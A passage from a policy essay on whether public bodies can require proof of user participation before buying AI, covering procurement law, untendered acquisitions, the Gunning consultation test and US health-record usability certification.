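Control of the software is often a bigger obstacle to such changes than money. The Free Software Foundation Europe, in *Public Procurement Act* (2026), criticises the proposal for doing too little about vendor lock-in. It wants all public software purchases to be guided by the rights to use, study, share and improve software. A council with those rights could have another firm make the changes claimants asked for, rather than having to persuade the original vendor.

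### The UK, the WTO and the United States

British law keeps the EU's four routes but words them slightly differently. Under the Procurement Act 2023, award criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract, which includes any aspect of how the supplier produces the goods or services. They must also be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate. A British council could therefore make much the same case for a participation requirement as a Dutch council could.

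In section 22 of the Act, "conditions of participation" are the conditions a supplier must satisfy to be eligible for the contract, and have nothing to do with user participation. An authority may set them only as a proportionate way to ensure that suppliers have the legal and financial capacity or the technical ability to perform the contract. A council that wants to require that claimants took part in the design should put that requirement in the specification, the award criteria or the contract terms instead.

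British buyers already use award criteria for social aims. New rules double the weight of social value to 20% on £5 million contracts and score bidders on creating jobs instead of on net zero, according to *Job creation to replace net zero in £90bn public contract scoring* (Young, 2026). Procurement can therefore accommodate a policy goal less obviously connected to the product than user involvement is, but ministers can also drop such a goal quickly.

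The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement binds the EU, the UK, the United States and other members that have joined it, for the agencies and contract values each has listed. It has no express test of a link to the subject matter, but it allows specifications to cover how a supplier produces goods or provides services, unless they create unnecessary obstacles to international trade. Like the Procurement Act, it uses "conditions for participation" to mean supplier eligibility, and it limits them to what is essential. A foreign vendor would have most reason to object if a buyer accepted only work done with local residents before the tender, or required the vendor to hire a local firm to run the sessions. The agreement prohibits "offsets", conditions that encourage local development, such as a demand for domestic content. Asking every bidder to involve the people the system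 will judge is easier to defend, because a foreign company can do that as well as a domestic one.

In the United States, federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government began to rewrite in 2025. President Trump had ordered officials to keep only the provisions that statutes require or that sound purchasing otherwise needs, and to consider having those not required by statute expire after four years unless renewed. Officials released the new text in parts that year, and agencies began using it before formal rulemaking. The underlying statutes did not change, and one of them allows restrictive conditions in a tender only as far as the agency's needs or another law justifies them. An agency could plausibly say that it needs software that claimants have helped to test and correct, since errors in benefit decisions lead to appeals and cost it money. It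 would be much harder for the agency to show that it needs a vendor that consults the public as a general practice.

US law makes two versions of the requirement particularly hard to impose. The first is a standard certificate in which every federal contractor declares that it has involved users. Congress allows new certification requirements in the Federal Acquisition Regulation only if they have a basis in statute or the head of federal procurement policy approves a written justification. The second is a special term in a contract for an ordinary commercial product. Apart from terms the law requires, agencies buying such products should keep to customary commercial terms as far as practicable, and vendors do not customarily promise to involve benefit claimants. An agency could still put such a term into a contract for customised software, but a participation requirement for all federal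 AI purchases would be much easier to defend legally if Congress enacted it.

So a public buyer may lawfully refuse to buy an AI system without evidence of user participation, at least where the evidence concerns that system and the demand is proportionate to the contract. This covers most of the first of the four claims behind the proposal. The larger weakness is that many AI systems reach public employees without a tender in which a buyer could require such evidence.

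### Purchases that never reach a tender

The best evidence on these routes comes from American cities, which follow their own and their states' purchasing laws rather than the FAR. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation departments, and a few specialised in procurement or vendor relations. The researchers also read the purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies they could get from the cities.

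The researchers conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. Their nineteen interviews show that these other routes exist and how they work, but not what share of AI arrives by each, because the study did not count purchases. They found the cities through personal contacts, the sample leans towards large ones, and they did not interview vendors or residents. Still, they spoke to the staff who were supposed to know what AI their city had, and some of those staff could not find out.

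Many AI tools cost too little to require competitive bidding. Local policies let employees use a government purchasing card to buy things below a certain price without inviting bids, though cities differ in the price limit and in how closely they review such purchases. One procurement director described the cost limits as a way to "triage risk" by dollar value. That works tolerably well for office supplies, but an AI subscription can cost very little and still affect how a caseworker writes about a family. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, departments could spend up to a five-figure sum with hardly any central oversight, and the information technology department often learned of purchases only afterwards.

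Larger legal systems have the same gap at higher contract values. The European Union's directive applies only to contracts at or above set thresholds, which since January 2026 have been €140,000 for most central government purchases of goods and services and €216,000 for local ones. A small council's software licence can easily cost less. The council can still demand participation, but it may have no formal specification or scoring process to put the demand in.

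Gifts would escape the condition more completely. In 2018 the public learned that the New Orleans police had been using predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Palantir had donated the software, so the arrangement did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025, *Want Accountable AI in Government?*). Key officials and council members did not know that the partnership existed, so residents had little chance to take part in the decision.

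European law would probably not have covered the donation either. According to a recital reproduced by vLex, a legal database, the directive covers only acquisitions "for consideration", meaning that the buyer gives something in return. In 2020 the Court of Justice considered an offer to give Slovenia's interior ministry access to a legal information system for €0. It held that a contract is not a public contract if the buyer owes nothing in return, even if the supplier hopes to gain a useful reference. A rule can close this gap by covering any AI that an agency accepts, whether or not the agency pays for it. One large city in the American study already sends donations through the same central review as purchases, because a gift still comes with a contract and a description of the work.

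Shared contracts cause a different problem. An American city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, and European and British authorities can buy through framework agreements, which fix the main terms for many buyers at once. This saves small authorities a lot of work. But a city that piggybacks can get a product without involving its own residents, even if the first city involved theirs, and it often cannot add participation terms that the first city left out. Johnson and colleagues found that piggybacking often involved no renegotiation, and EU law forbids substantial changes to the terms of a framework when an authority buys through it. A sensible rule would apply to the shared contract and again when each authority decides how to use the product.

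A shared purchase can also have a very low price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration arranged for US federal agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency. That price is far below the $15,000 threshold under which federal buyers have generally been able to skip competition since October 2025.

AI is hardest to control when it arrives without a new purchase. Vendors add AI features to software that an agency already has, sometimes without telling its staff. City employees described struggling to switch off AI features in office software they could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uneasy about its AI notetaker, but few cities can give up their email or records system. When an update adds a feature, the agency has already chosen the vendor and signed the terms. A participation requirement could apply only if the original contract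 obliged the vendor to announce new AI features and leave them off until the agency approved them.

Three of the seven cities had tried to cover these routes with an AI review separate from the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and specialists assess the risks, even if the tool is free. A participation requirement in such a review would cover many purchases that a clause in tender documents would miss. It would still depend on employees asking for a review and on reviewers having the authority to refuse a purchase. In one city with a mandatory review, a vendor called basic performance information "proprietary" and the director declined to buy. In others, reviewers had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

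These experiences suggest that vendors might resist even a lawful participation requirement. Cities had trouble getting far simpler things from them, including accuracy figures for different demographic groups and assurances that vendors would not train their models on city data. Some vendors would not amend their contract terms at all. A large city can reject such a vendor and expect another bid, but a small city that asks for a record of how claimants shaped the product may get no bids and then have to drop the requirement or the project.

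### Models whose makers never met the residents

General-purpose models make the requirement harder to define and enforce. A company trains one model for customers around the world, and a council in Oxfordshire may use it to summarise benefit claimants' case notes. The developer has never met those claimants and could not have anticipated this use in any detail. If the council insists that claimants must have shaped the model itself, it cannot buy any of the leading models. It could instead accept that the developer once asked a panel of the public how the model should behave, but those people may never have claimed a benefit and did not know that the model would read claimants' files.

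The legal link is also weaker for a general assistant than for claim-scoring software. A contract for scoring software has the claimants' situation as its stated subject. A contract for a general assistant may provide only 500 staff accounts, and the council will find out later how staff use them. Caseworkers are clearly connected to such a contract because they will use the product. A requirement about claimants looks only remotely connected to it, unless the council defines the purchase more narrowly, for instance as an assistant for handling benefit claims.

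One reply is to apply the condition to local configuration and use, but not to the making of the model. The council can deliver participation at that stage. Claimants and caseworkers could help decide whether the assistant should read case notes at all, which documents it can open, what its standing instructions contain, and whether a summary goes into the file before the claimant has seen it. They could also settle which tasks staff must do without it. Many of these choices affect a claimant more directly than anything the developer did, and most cost little to change. The vendor need not have met anyone in advance, so the condition does not favour a company that already works in the area.

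It also fits the law better. A council can require configuration work with users as part of the service it is buying, or it can keep the condition out of the tender and impose it on itself as a rule about use. A rule about use would cover donated software, cheap subscriptions and new features in existing products, which a rule about buying tends to miss. But like the American and Canadian rules described earlier, it lets a council sign the contract before users take part. To hear from users about both the purchase and the use, a council would need to involve them before it signed and again before each significant new use.

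Even this arrangement is hard to apply to free tools. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a public chatbot, the council has no local configuration to discuss and can only decide whether staff may do this. It could make that decision with claimants and caseworkers, but it would have to train staff and check that they followed it.

Local participation also cannot change what data the developer trained the model on, how well it handles a regional dialect or a less common language, or what it refuses to do. Claimants can discover such faults in testing and persuade the council not to use the model for a particular task. But testing may come late, as it did in the American cities, which had to sign a contract before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. The vendor can also replace the model after claimants have agreed to how the council uses it, so that the participation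 record describes a system that no longer exists. A contract could give the council notice of the change and time to test the new version with users, if the vendor would sign it.

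## How can genuine participation be told apart from box-ticking?

The official who approves an AI purchase probably did not attend the agency's meetings with users, and must judge from the participation record alone. That record can distinguish genuine participation from box-ticking only if an agency would find it hard to produce through a sham process. An attendance list is not enough, because an agency that has already chosen its vendor can get people to attend a meeting as easily as one that is still deciding.

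Some invented figures show why some documents are better evidence of genuine participation than others. Suppose that half of all participation processes are shams, and that 95% of genuine processes and 90% of sham ones can supply an attendance list. An official who sees a list should put the chance of genuine participation at about 51%, up from 50%. Suppose also that 70% of genuine processes but only 10% of sham ones can supply a draft specification with users' amendments, dated before the tender. That document would raise the chance to about 88%. But a rule requiring it would also reject 30% of genuine processes, such as one run by a small council that listened carefully to users but kept poor notes.

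### Evidence that is hard to stage

This table ranks common kinds of evidence, from the easiest to stage to the hardest.

| Evidence | How an agency could produce it without listening | What would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who attended or responded | Advertise widely after making the decision | Very little |
| Satisfaction survey | Run a pleasant session and ask whether people enjoyed it | Asking participants what they think they changed |
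| The agency's summary of what users said | Leave out or soften the awkward parts | Participants correct the text before publication |
| List of the groups that took part | Invite people who already agree | An independent organisation chooses them |
| Drafts from before and after the sessions | Hold back planned changes and credit them to users | Dates that match the published tender |
| Log that traces each demand to a change or a reasoned refusal | Log only the easy demands | Participants can add what is missing |

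Response counts are weak evidence of genuine participation, even when they are accurate. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared government consultations on AI policy in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 responses. They concluded that officials in all three countries failed to create a feedback loop with the people who responded. The totals also don't show who responded. In Colombia, academics submitted 42 of the 73 responses.

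An agency can get the answers it wants by choosing participants who are likely to give them, so it matters who did the recruiting. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually recruited participants themselves. Several projects documented recruitment too poorly to classify. Some left out affected people who were hard to reach. One team building a tool for healthcare workers, for example, did not include their patients. Such gaps do not necessarily reflect bad faith. The five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed all relied heavily on personal networks, and one said that a small, biased sample of a missing group would have been better than none. But a buyer who is told only that stakeholders attended cannot tell whether they were chosen for convenience or for their likely views.

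Refusals recorded in the log are better evidence of genuine participation than changes are. Any agency can list a few small improvements, such as friendlier wording on a screen. An agency running a sham process has less reason to record the demands it rejected and give reasons that the people who made them can dispute. But a buyer should not require a minimum number of changes, because users may like the plan as it is, and a quota would encourage agencies to hold back their own improvements and present them as concessions.

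Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, sets a similar minimum for entries in a public atlas of participatory AI projects. An entry should state the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. A claim of participation without this information counts as insufficiently documented. Readers can examine an entry that includes it, but Mushkani does not treat such an entry as proof that the participation was good.

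### The test that English courts apply

Judges in England have been separating real consultations from sham ones for decades. Their test comes from a 1985 case against Brent council in London, known as *Gunning*. The barrister Stephen Sedley proposed four requirements there, which the Court of Appeal later adopted, according to Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), a note from a group of barristers:

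1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for the proposals to let people consider them intelligently and respond.
3. It allows adequate time for this.
4. It conscientiously takes the responses into account when it makes its final decision.

The Gunning principles govern how an authority consults when statute or common law requires it to, but they don't create a general duty to consult before buying software.

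The UK Supreme Court endorsed the Gunning principles for fair consultation in October 2014, in a case about support for people on low incomes. Neither it nor its predecessor, the House of Lords, had done so before, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014). Central government had reduced the money it gave councils for relief from council tax, a local property tax. Each council had to design its own relief scheme and consult on a draft. Haringey, in north London, proposed to cover the shortfall by cutting relief for claimants below pension age by 18% to 22%. The council's questionnaire asked how to share the cut among claimants, but the council did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves.

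In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court unanimously found a council's consultation unlawful. The council had received 1,287 responses, of which only about 20 mentioned other ways to find the money it needed. In the main judgment, Lord Wilson held that fairness required the council to refer briefly to the alternatives and explain why it had rejected them. Lord Reed reasoned that Parliament had imposed this particular duty to consult so that the public could participate in the decision, and that people could not do so meaningfully without an outline of the realistic alternatives.

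Haringey could have produced a respectable record of participation. Its consultation drew plenty of responses, and a log might even have shown a change, since the final scheme spared disabled claimants and the draft did not. The consultation failed because it left out the biggest question. A council would make much the same mistake if it asked claimants where to set risk-score thresholds without mentioning that it could instead hire more caseworkers or simplify the claim form.

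The case also shows the limits of relying on courts. The High Court and the Court of Appeal had both rejected the challenge, so judges disagreed about the same consultation. The Supreme Court ruled 21 months after Haringey adopted its scheme, and it declined to order a new consultation because it considered that disproportionate. A buyer who applies the same test before signing a contract can still require the agency to consult properly.

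Conscientious consideration is the hardest of the four requirements to prove, because it concerns what officials were thinking. The best available evidence is whether their stated reasons respond to what people said. A general statement such as "We noted all comments" is weak evidence, because officials could make it after any consultation.

### Who speaks, and what happens to dissent

The Gunning principles give little guidance on who should represent the people affected. The UN treaty on disabled people's rights requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people through their representative organisations. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 7* (2018) interprets this duty as covering measures that affect disabled people directly or indirectly, and gives disability pensions as an example. The duty would therefore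 clearly apply to software that assesses disability benefits.

An organisation counts as representative only if disabled people lead, direct and govern it and make up a clear majority of its members. It should also be independent of public authorities. The committee distinguishes such organisations from those "for" disabled people, which may provide services and so have a conflict of interest. For benefit software, the equivalent distinction would be between a claimants' group and a charity that advises claimants under a council contract. The charity may know a lot about how claims go wrong, but it also has an interest in keeping its contract.

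Several of the committee's other requirements would work as tests of a participation record:

- The authority starts early and treats involvement as a mandatory step before approval.
- It keeps involving people, instead of holding a single event.
- It explains, in a form participants can understand, how it considered their views and why it decided as it did.
- It pays for travel and provides accessible information.
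- It protects people who dissent from intimidation and reprisals.

An authority that claims a decision needs no consultation has to prove that the decision would not disproportionately affect disabled people. The US federal rule instead lets agencies judge when feedback is "appropriate". The committee also wants independent bodies to monitor compliance, and lists remedies that include suspending a procedure, returning it to an earlier stage and quashing the decision. These remedies go further than the declaration in the Haringey case, but a general comment is guidance on a treaty and does not bind governments as the treaty does.

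The committee is less convincing on measurement. It calls for "verifiable indicators" and gives two examples. One, the number of representatives involved in decision-making, is only a headcount. The other, an explanation of the scope of their participation in proposals to amend laws, is more useful.

### How much participation in AI has been consultation

A buyer also needs to know how common weak participation is, to judge how much benefit of the doubt a record deserves. In the most detailed count, now a few years old, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*) examined 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. They placed the projects on a scale with four levels, in which participants are consulted, discuss options that others have set, collaborate on designs, or own the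 process. Most projects were consultative.

All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight allowed input on the model, such as which data it used or where to set its decision thresholds. Project leads chose the participants in 74 cases. Of 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

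None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but the sample almost guaranteed that result because Delgado and colleagues looked only for papers about designing AI systems. If participants had persuaded a team to drop the idea at the start, there would probably have been no such paper. The projects also came from published research, which may not resemble public purchasing.

More recent counts do not show whether practice has improved. Of the 131 projects in Mushkani's atlas, 39 are community-led, 26 involve co-design and only six are public consultations, but the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Much of what Delgado and colleagues counted would therefore have been excluded. The atlas also grades the evidence for 25 entries at C, the lowest of three grades. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied the four-level scale to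 59 papers that used imagined futures to study technology, and found that 21 consulted people and 17 collaborated with them. These papers are a different kind of work, and not all of them concern AI.

Evidence from companies is closer to what a public buyer will encounter. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies did involve stakeholders, but mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance. A vendor's customer is the public agency, not the benefit claimant, so the vendor can truthfully report working closely with users without ever involving a claimant. A participation requirement would also strengthen the compliance motive, which risks encouraging box-ticking.

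Critics call the misuse of participatory work "participation-washing". *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation as work includes the unpaid work people do when a company trains a model on their data without asking. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which communities help decide whether to build the system at all. Sloane and colleagues also want a database of participation failures, which buyers could compare with a vendor's account.

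*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, describes how large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost. Consumers got some benefit, but participants did not necessarily benefit and were unlikely to gain any power. Birhane and colleagues also insist that people must know they are participating. By that standard, a council cannot count claimants as participants just because their past cases trained its scoring software.

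The critique is useful for spotting false claims, but its standard can be too high for an ordinary purchase. A council that wants claimants to test whether a letter is clear does not need a long-term partnership with them, but it shouldn't present the test as evidence that they supported the system.

### The objection that records select what they record

All the tests so far assume that a better record gives a better view of participation. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that documentation is part of the problem. They call it the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify social life so that they can administer it. Their argument runs as follows:

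1. An agency can account only for what it has recorded.
2. Officials set the categories for recording participation before anyone takes part, through tender language, ethics templates and reporting formats.
3. Those categories suit comments that the agency can handle, such as a worry about data security. They do not suit a demand to abandon the system, or testimony that it treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.
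4. Such input therefore drops out of the record or enters it in a milder form, for instance as one preference to weigh against others. This can happen even when every official acts in good faith.
5. A legal duty to prove participation still requires agencies to document and verify it, so it repeats the selection. More detailed forms only filter the input more finely.

The result would be worse than useless paperwork, because the agency could truthfully report that it had consulted people while leaving out what they most wanted to tell it. Pandey and Saxena also argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without responding substantively is itself harmful, because it wears down their capacity to act politically.

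They support this with a close reading of 22 documents: eight about a tool that scores child-welfare referrals in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and seven each about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. The documents include tenders, an ethics review, evaluations, ordinances and a lawsuit petition. The researchers coded each for five things:

- Voice representation: whether the community appears through direct quotation, paraphrase or statistics, or not at all.
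- Input language: whether the text describes what people contributed as feedback, concern, opposition or refusal.
- Decision language: how the institution justifies its decision, for example as "data-driven" or an operational necessity.
- Structural position: whether community views appear in an appendix or as a condition for acting.
- Absence markers: what people said elsewhere that is missing from the official document.

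Their worked example is a passage from Allegheny County's 2019 list of frequently asked questions, which describes community engagement as a priority and mentions "six project-specific meetings". The county is the grammatical subject, and no family is quoted. The passage describes the community's input only by counting meetings, and it gives no decision or reason. Its prominent place in the document makes engagement look central. It omits what people said at the meetings, a gap the researchers could see only by reading the county's separate process evaluation. The same five questions would expose many weak participation records, whether or not the larger theory is right.

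However, a study of documents can show only that a demand is missing from a text, not whether officials heard it, discussed it and rejected it. A list of frequently asked questions may also leave out a demand because it is meant to be short. Two researchers coded all the documents and settled differences by discussion, but did not report how often they had agreed. Their method calls for comparing the official documents in each case with one written by the community, but their list includes no community document for Allegheny. All three cases are American and involved organised opposition.

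The fifth step has the least support. The study does not compare similar agencies with and without a duty to document, which would be needed to show that the duty causes the loss of strong objections. The cases partly suggest the opposite. Oakland had the strongest legal duty, and it is the case where Pandey and Saxena find that participation partly escaped the trap. In Detroit, opposition was plainly visible in the record, but the council outvoted it.

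The selection they describe is real, though, and the Haringey case is better evidence of it than some of their own documents. The questionnaire asked only how to share out a cut, and about 98% of responses suggested no way to avoid it. An official relying on that record would have concluded that hardly anyone wanted an alternative.

### Can a better record answer the objection?

If a form can discourage objections by leaving no space for them, one response is to require that space. The agency would have to ask every participant whether it should buy the system at all, and publish the tally and the reasons given. This addresses the third step of the argument. Pandey and Saxena recommend publicly documenting dissent and demands not to deploy, so they object more to records kept on the agency's terms than to records in general. An official could still write "none raised", but if the agency has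 asked forty claimants whose payments the software might delay, a complete lack of objections should make the buyer suspicious.

Participants could also write part of the record themselves. The agency would attach their statement unedited, including any minority view, which would make it harder to turn a refusal into a "concern". Mushkani's atlas similarly keeps outside comments separate from the official entry, so that criticism does not disappear when someone revises the entry. But writing takes time and confidence, and claimants may be reluctant to criticise the office that pays their rent. Anonymous statements, help from an independent organisation and the protection against reprisals that the UN committee calls for would make it easier.

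Neither reply gives participants any power, since an agency can publish an angry statement in full and still sign the contract the next day. A third reply is therefore to give an outside body the power to refuse. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a binding power of refusal that existed before any particular consultation, a review body independent of the agency it oversaw, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly review. *The urban right to AI* similarly counts surveys and one-off consultations as tokenism if they create no enforceable right of influence.

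An outside veto lets unelected people block a decision by elected councillors, and the most organised objectors may not speak for claimants who would prefer faster payments. A body without staff may also be unable to check what the agency tells it, as happened in Oakland. Letting the body refuse a purchase only when the evidence of participation is inadequate would avoid some of these problems, and councillors would still judge the merits of the software. Courts similarly can find a consultation unlawful without deciding what the policy should be.

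The three measures work best together. The compulsory question brings out objections, the participants' statement keeps officials from watering them down, and the outside body gives the agency a reason to answer them. An auditor could check whether the account was true by phoning a few participants. None of this would capture everything people wanted to express, but abolishing the record would not help them, because the agency could then ignore a demand to abandon the system without leaving any trace of it.

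### Two records of one project

Imagine that a council wants software to rank benefit claims for checking. Both of these records are invented. The first might read:

> The council appointed a supplier for its new claims system in May and held four evening workshops with the supplier in June. It invited residents through its newsletter, and 212 people attended. The supplier demonstrated the system and answered questions. Of those who filled in a feedback form, 91% rated the session good or very good. Participants welcomed faster decisions and asked for clearer wording. In response, the supplier rewrote three screens and added a help page.

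The second might read:

> A claimants' association chose 14 claimants and the staff union chose six caseworkers. They met three times between January and March, before the council published its tender in June. They received the draft specification, error rates from another council, and two alternatives to scoring: a shorter claim form and random checks. The council paid them for their time. Nine claimants opposed any scoring. The council decided to go ahead with it because it estimated that random checks would miss twice as much overpayment. It removed postcode from the permitted data and let caseworkers overrule a score. It refused to show claimants their scores because it feared this would help fraudsters. The participants dispute that reason in their two-page reply, which is attached unedited.

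| Test | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Were the proposals still at a formative stage? | No, the council had already appointed the supplier | Yes, the meetings ended before the tender |
| Did people have enough information, including alternatives? | No, they saw one product | Yes |
| Did they have enough time? | Doubtful, with one evening each | Yes, three meetings over three months |
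| Did the council conscientiously consider what they said? | No sign of it beyond easy requests | Probably, since it made changes and gave reasons for its refusals |
| Did someone independent choose the participants? | No, the council invited them | Yes |
| Could they object to the purchase itself? | Nobody asked them | Yes, and nine did |
| Is their own account attached? | No | Yes |

The first record would score better under a rule based on the number of participants, satisfaction scores or the number of changes to the software. In the second, the council overruled most of the claimants it consulted, which Arnstein might well have called placation. If a buyer accepts such a record, the requirement gives claimants a chance to change the software and an answer to their objections, but no power to stop the purchase.

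## What happened when product approval required proof of user involvement?

For years, health technology vendors have had to show that they tested their products with users before the products could be approved. The evidence comes mostly from usability testing, which is less than a participation requirement would demand. But these approvals show how vendors respond when they must provide evidence about users, and how carefully reviewers read it.

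### What vendors of health records must file

An electronic health record is the software in which clinicians read patients' histories, write notes and order drugs and tests. From 2011 the US government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt a certified system, and later reduced Medicare payments to those that had not adopted one. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, calls it voluntary in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). But a vendor without a certificate would have struggled to sell to hospitals, so certification worked much like a condition of purchase.

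One certification criterion, "safety-enhanced design", concerns users. ONC's *Safety-enhanced design* applies it to a dozen functions, such as ordering drugs and recording allergies. For each function, a vendor must do three things:

1. Follow a user-centred design process, in which designers study how people work and try out designs with them. The vendor must name the published standard it follows or describe its own process.
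2. Test the function with at least 10 participants.
3. Submit a report that gives the participants' occupations and experience, the tasks they attempted, and how often they succeeded or made errors.

ONC puts the reports online, so a hospital can read them before it buys. The vendor, not ONC, runs the tests, recruiting the participants, writing the tasks and reporting the results. A private certification body, which the vendor pays, compares the report with the criterion.

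### What the reports contained

Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, looked for the reports from 50 of the largest vendors and found 41. They published their findings in the medical journal JAMA in 2015 as *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*. Certification required vendors to state their user-centred design process, but 14 of the 41 certified vendors (34%) had not done so. Another 46% followed an industry standard, and 15% followed a process of their own.

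The tests often included too few participants or too few clinicians. According to Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards*, 63% of the vendors tested with fewer than the recommended 15 participants, and 17% tested systems intended for physicians without any physicians. Another 12% gave too little detail for the researchers to tell whether physicians took part. Only nine vendors tested with at least 15 people from clinical backgrounds. One used no clinicians, and two used their own employees.

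Some of these failings are more serious than others. ONC set no minimum number of participants at the time, so a vendor that tested with eight nurses had done less than experts advised but had not broken a rule. Stating no design process did break a rule, and a certifier could have noticed by checking whether the vendor had described one. McCann's *Many ONC-certified EHRs actually fail to meet certification standards* reports that third parties had certified these products as meeting the requirements.

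Some of the 14 vendors may have had a process but not described it. In a separate study, Ratwani and colleagues visited 11 vendors and found that some had specialist teams who tested designs with clinicians throughout development, while others thought user-centred design meant responding to customers' requests. The missing descriptions may therefore partly reflect confusion about what the rule meant, which a certifier could have cleared up by asking.

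In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large vendor, paid $155 million to settle US government claims, without admitting fault. The government alleged that the company had programmed the 16 drug codes used in the certification test into its software, which was supposed to be able to retrieve any drug code. The certifier had missed the problem, and the case began with a whistleblower. The case concerned a different criterion, but a vendor that knew a usability test in advance could rehearse for it in the same way.

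### Did certified records become easier or safer to use?

ONC tightened the criterion in its 2015 edition, which introduced the minimum of 10 participants per function, still below the 15 that experts recommended. In *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (2019), Gomes and Ratwani compared the satisfaction scores that vendors reported under the 2014 and 2015 editions. They found no statistically significant improvement.

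The vendors' scores averaged in the 70s on a standard 100-point usability scale. When Melnick and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 870 US physicians in 2017–18, the records they used at work scored an average of 46. The comparison is rough, because the mix of products differed and unhappy physicians may have been more likely to respond. But vendors' tests would tend to produce higher scores, because participants do a short, prepared task on a clean system, while physicians on a ward deal with alerts, interruptions and whatever the hospital has added to the software.

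The changes hospitals make to certified software greatly affect how often physicians make errors. For *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018), Ratwani and colleagues asked 12 to 15 emergency physicians at each of four hospitals to carry out the same tasks. Two hospitals used software from Epic and two from Cerner, the largest vendors. When physicians prescribed a steroid in gradually falling doses, the error rate ranged from 17% at one hospital to 50% at another. Results also differed between hospitals with the same vendor, because each had configured the product differently. The certificate covers the vendor's version rather than the configured versions used to treat patients, and this problem is more acute for general-purpose AI.

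*Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (Howe and colleagues, 2018) is based on a search of 1.7 million patient safety reports, mostly from Pennsylvania. In 557 of them, staff explicitly suggested that the usability of an electronic health record had contributed to possible harm. This is a tiny share, but the researchers counted only reports that named a vendor or product, and staff do not report every error.

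These studies show that certified products could still be hard to use, and that a report in the approved format was poor evidence that a product was easy to use. They can't isolate the effect of the criterion, because almost every US hospital adopted certified software, which left few uncertified products for comparison. The software might have been worse without the rule.

### From a test report to a signature

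In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the criterion. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, gives the agency's reasons: vendors had widely adopted the underlying practices, few people used the published information, and the administrative costs were no longer worthwhile. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains that removing a criterion does not mean the capability behind it has become unimportant.

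The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, went less far than the proposal. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The safety-enhanced design criterion remains, but *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an analysis for investors, reports that vendors will attest that they meet it instead of testing the finished product with users (summative tests). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

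Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, writes that regulators "held the line" on usability. They kept the usability obligation but gave up most of the means of checking it. In 2015, Ratwani and colleagues could discover that vendors had tested with too few clinicians because the vendors had to file the numbers, which a signed statement would not have revealed.

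Still, the complaint that few people used the reports is fair, and it would apply equally to published participation records that nobody opens. In the same rule, ONC also dropped its requirement that vendors show clinicians how they trained and validated predictive AI tools because, as Gayed reports, busy clinicians made little use of the information. One response is to give the information to a reviewer with the time and authority to act on it, rather than expect each clinician to read it between patients.

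In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), ASTP/ONC also complained that many people assumed certification tested security in depth, when vendors only had to demonstrate basic features. Council officials could similarly take a certificate of user involvement to mean that claimants had supported the product.

The agency had also planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but relented after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least bargaining power to get those features into a contract. Small councils that buy AI are in a similar position. A central reviewer could demand evidence from a vendor that would ignore a request from Cherwell.

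### Medical devices and the power to refuse

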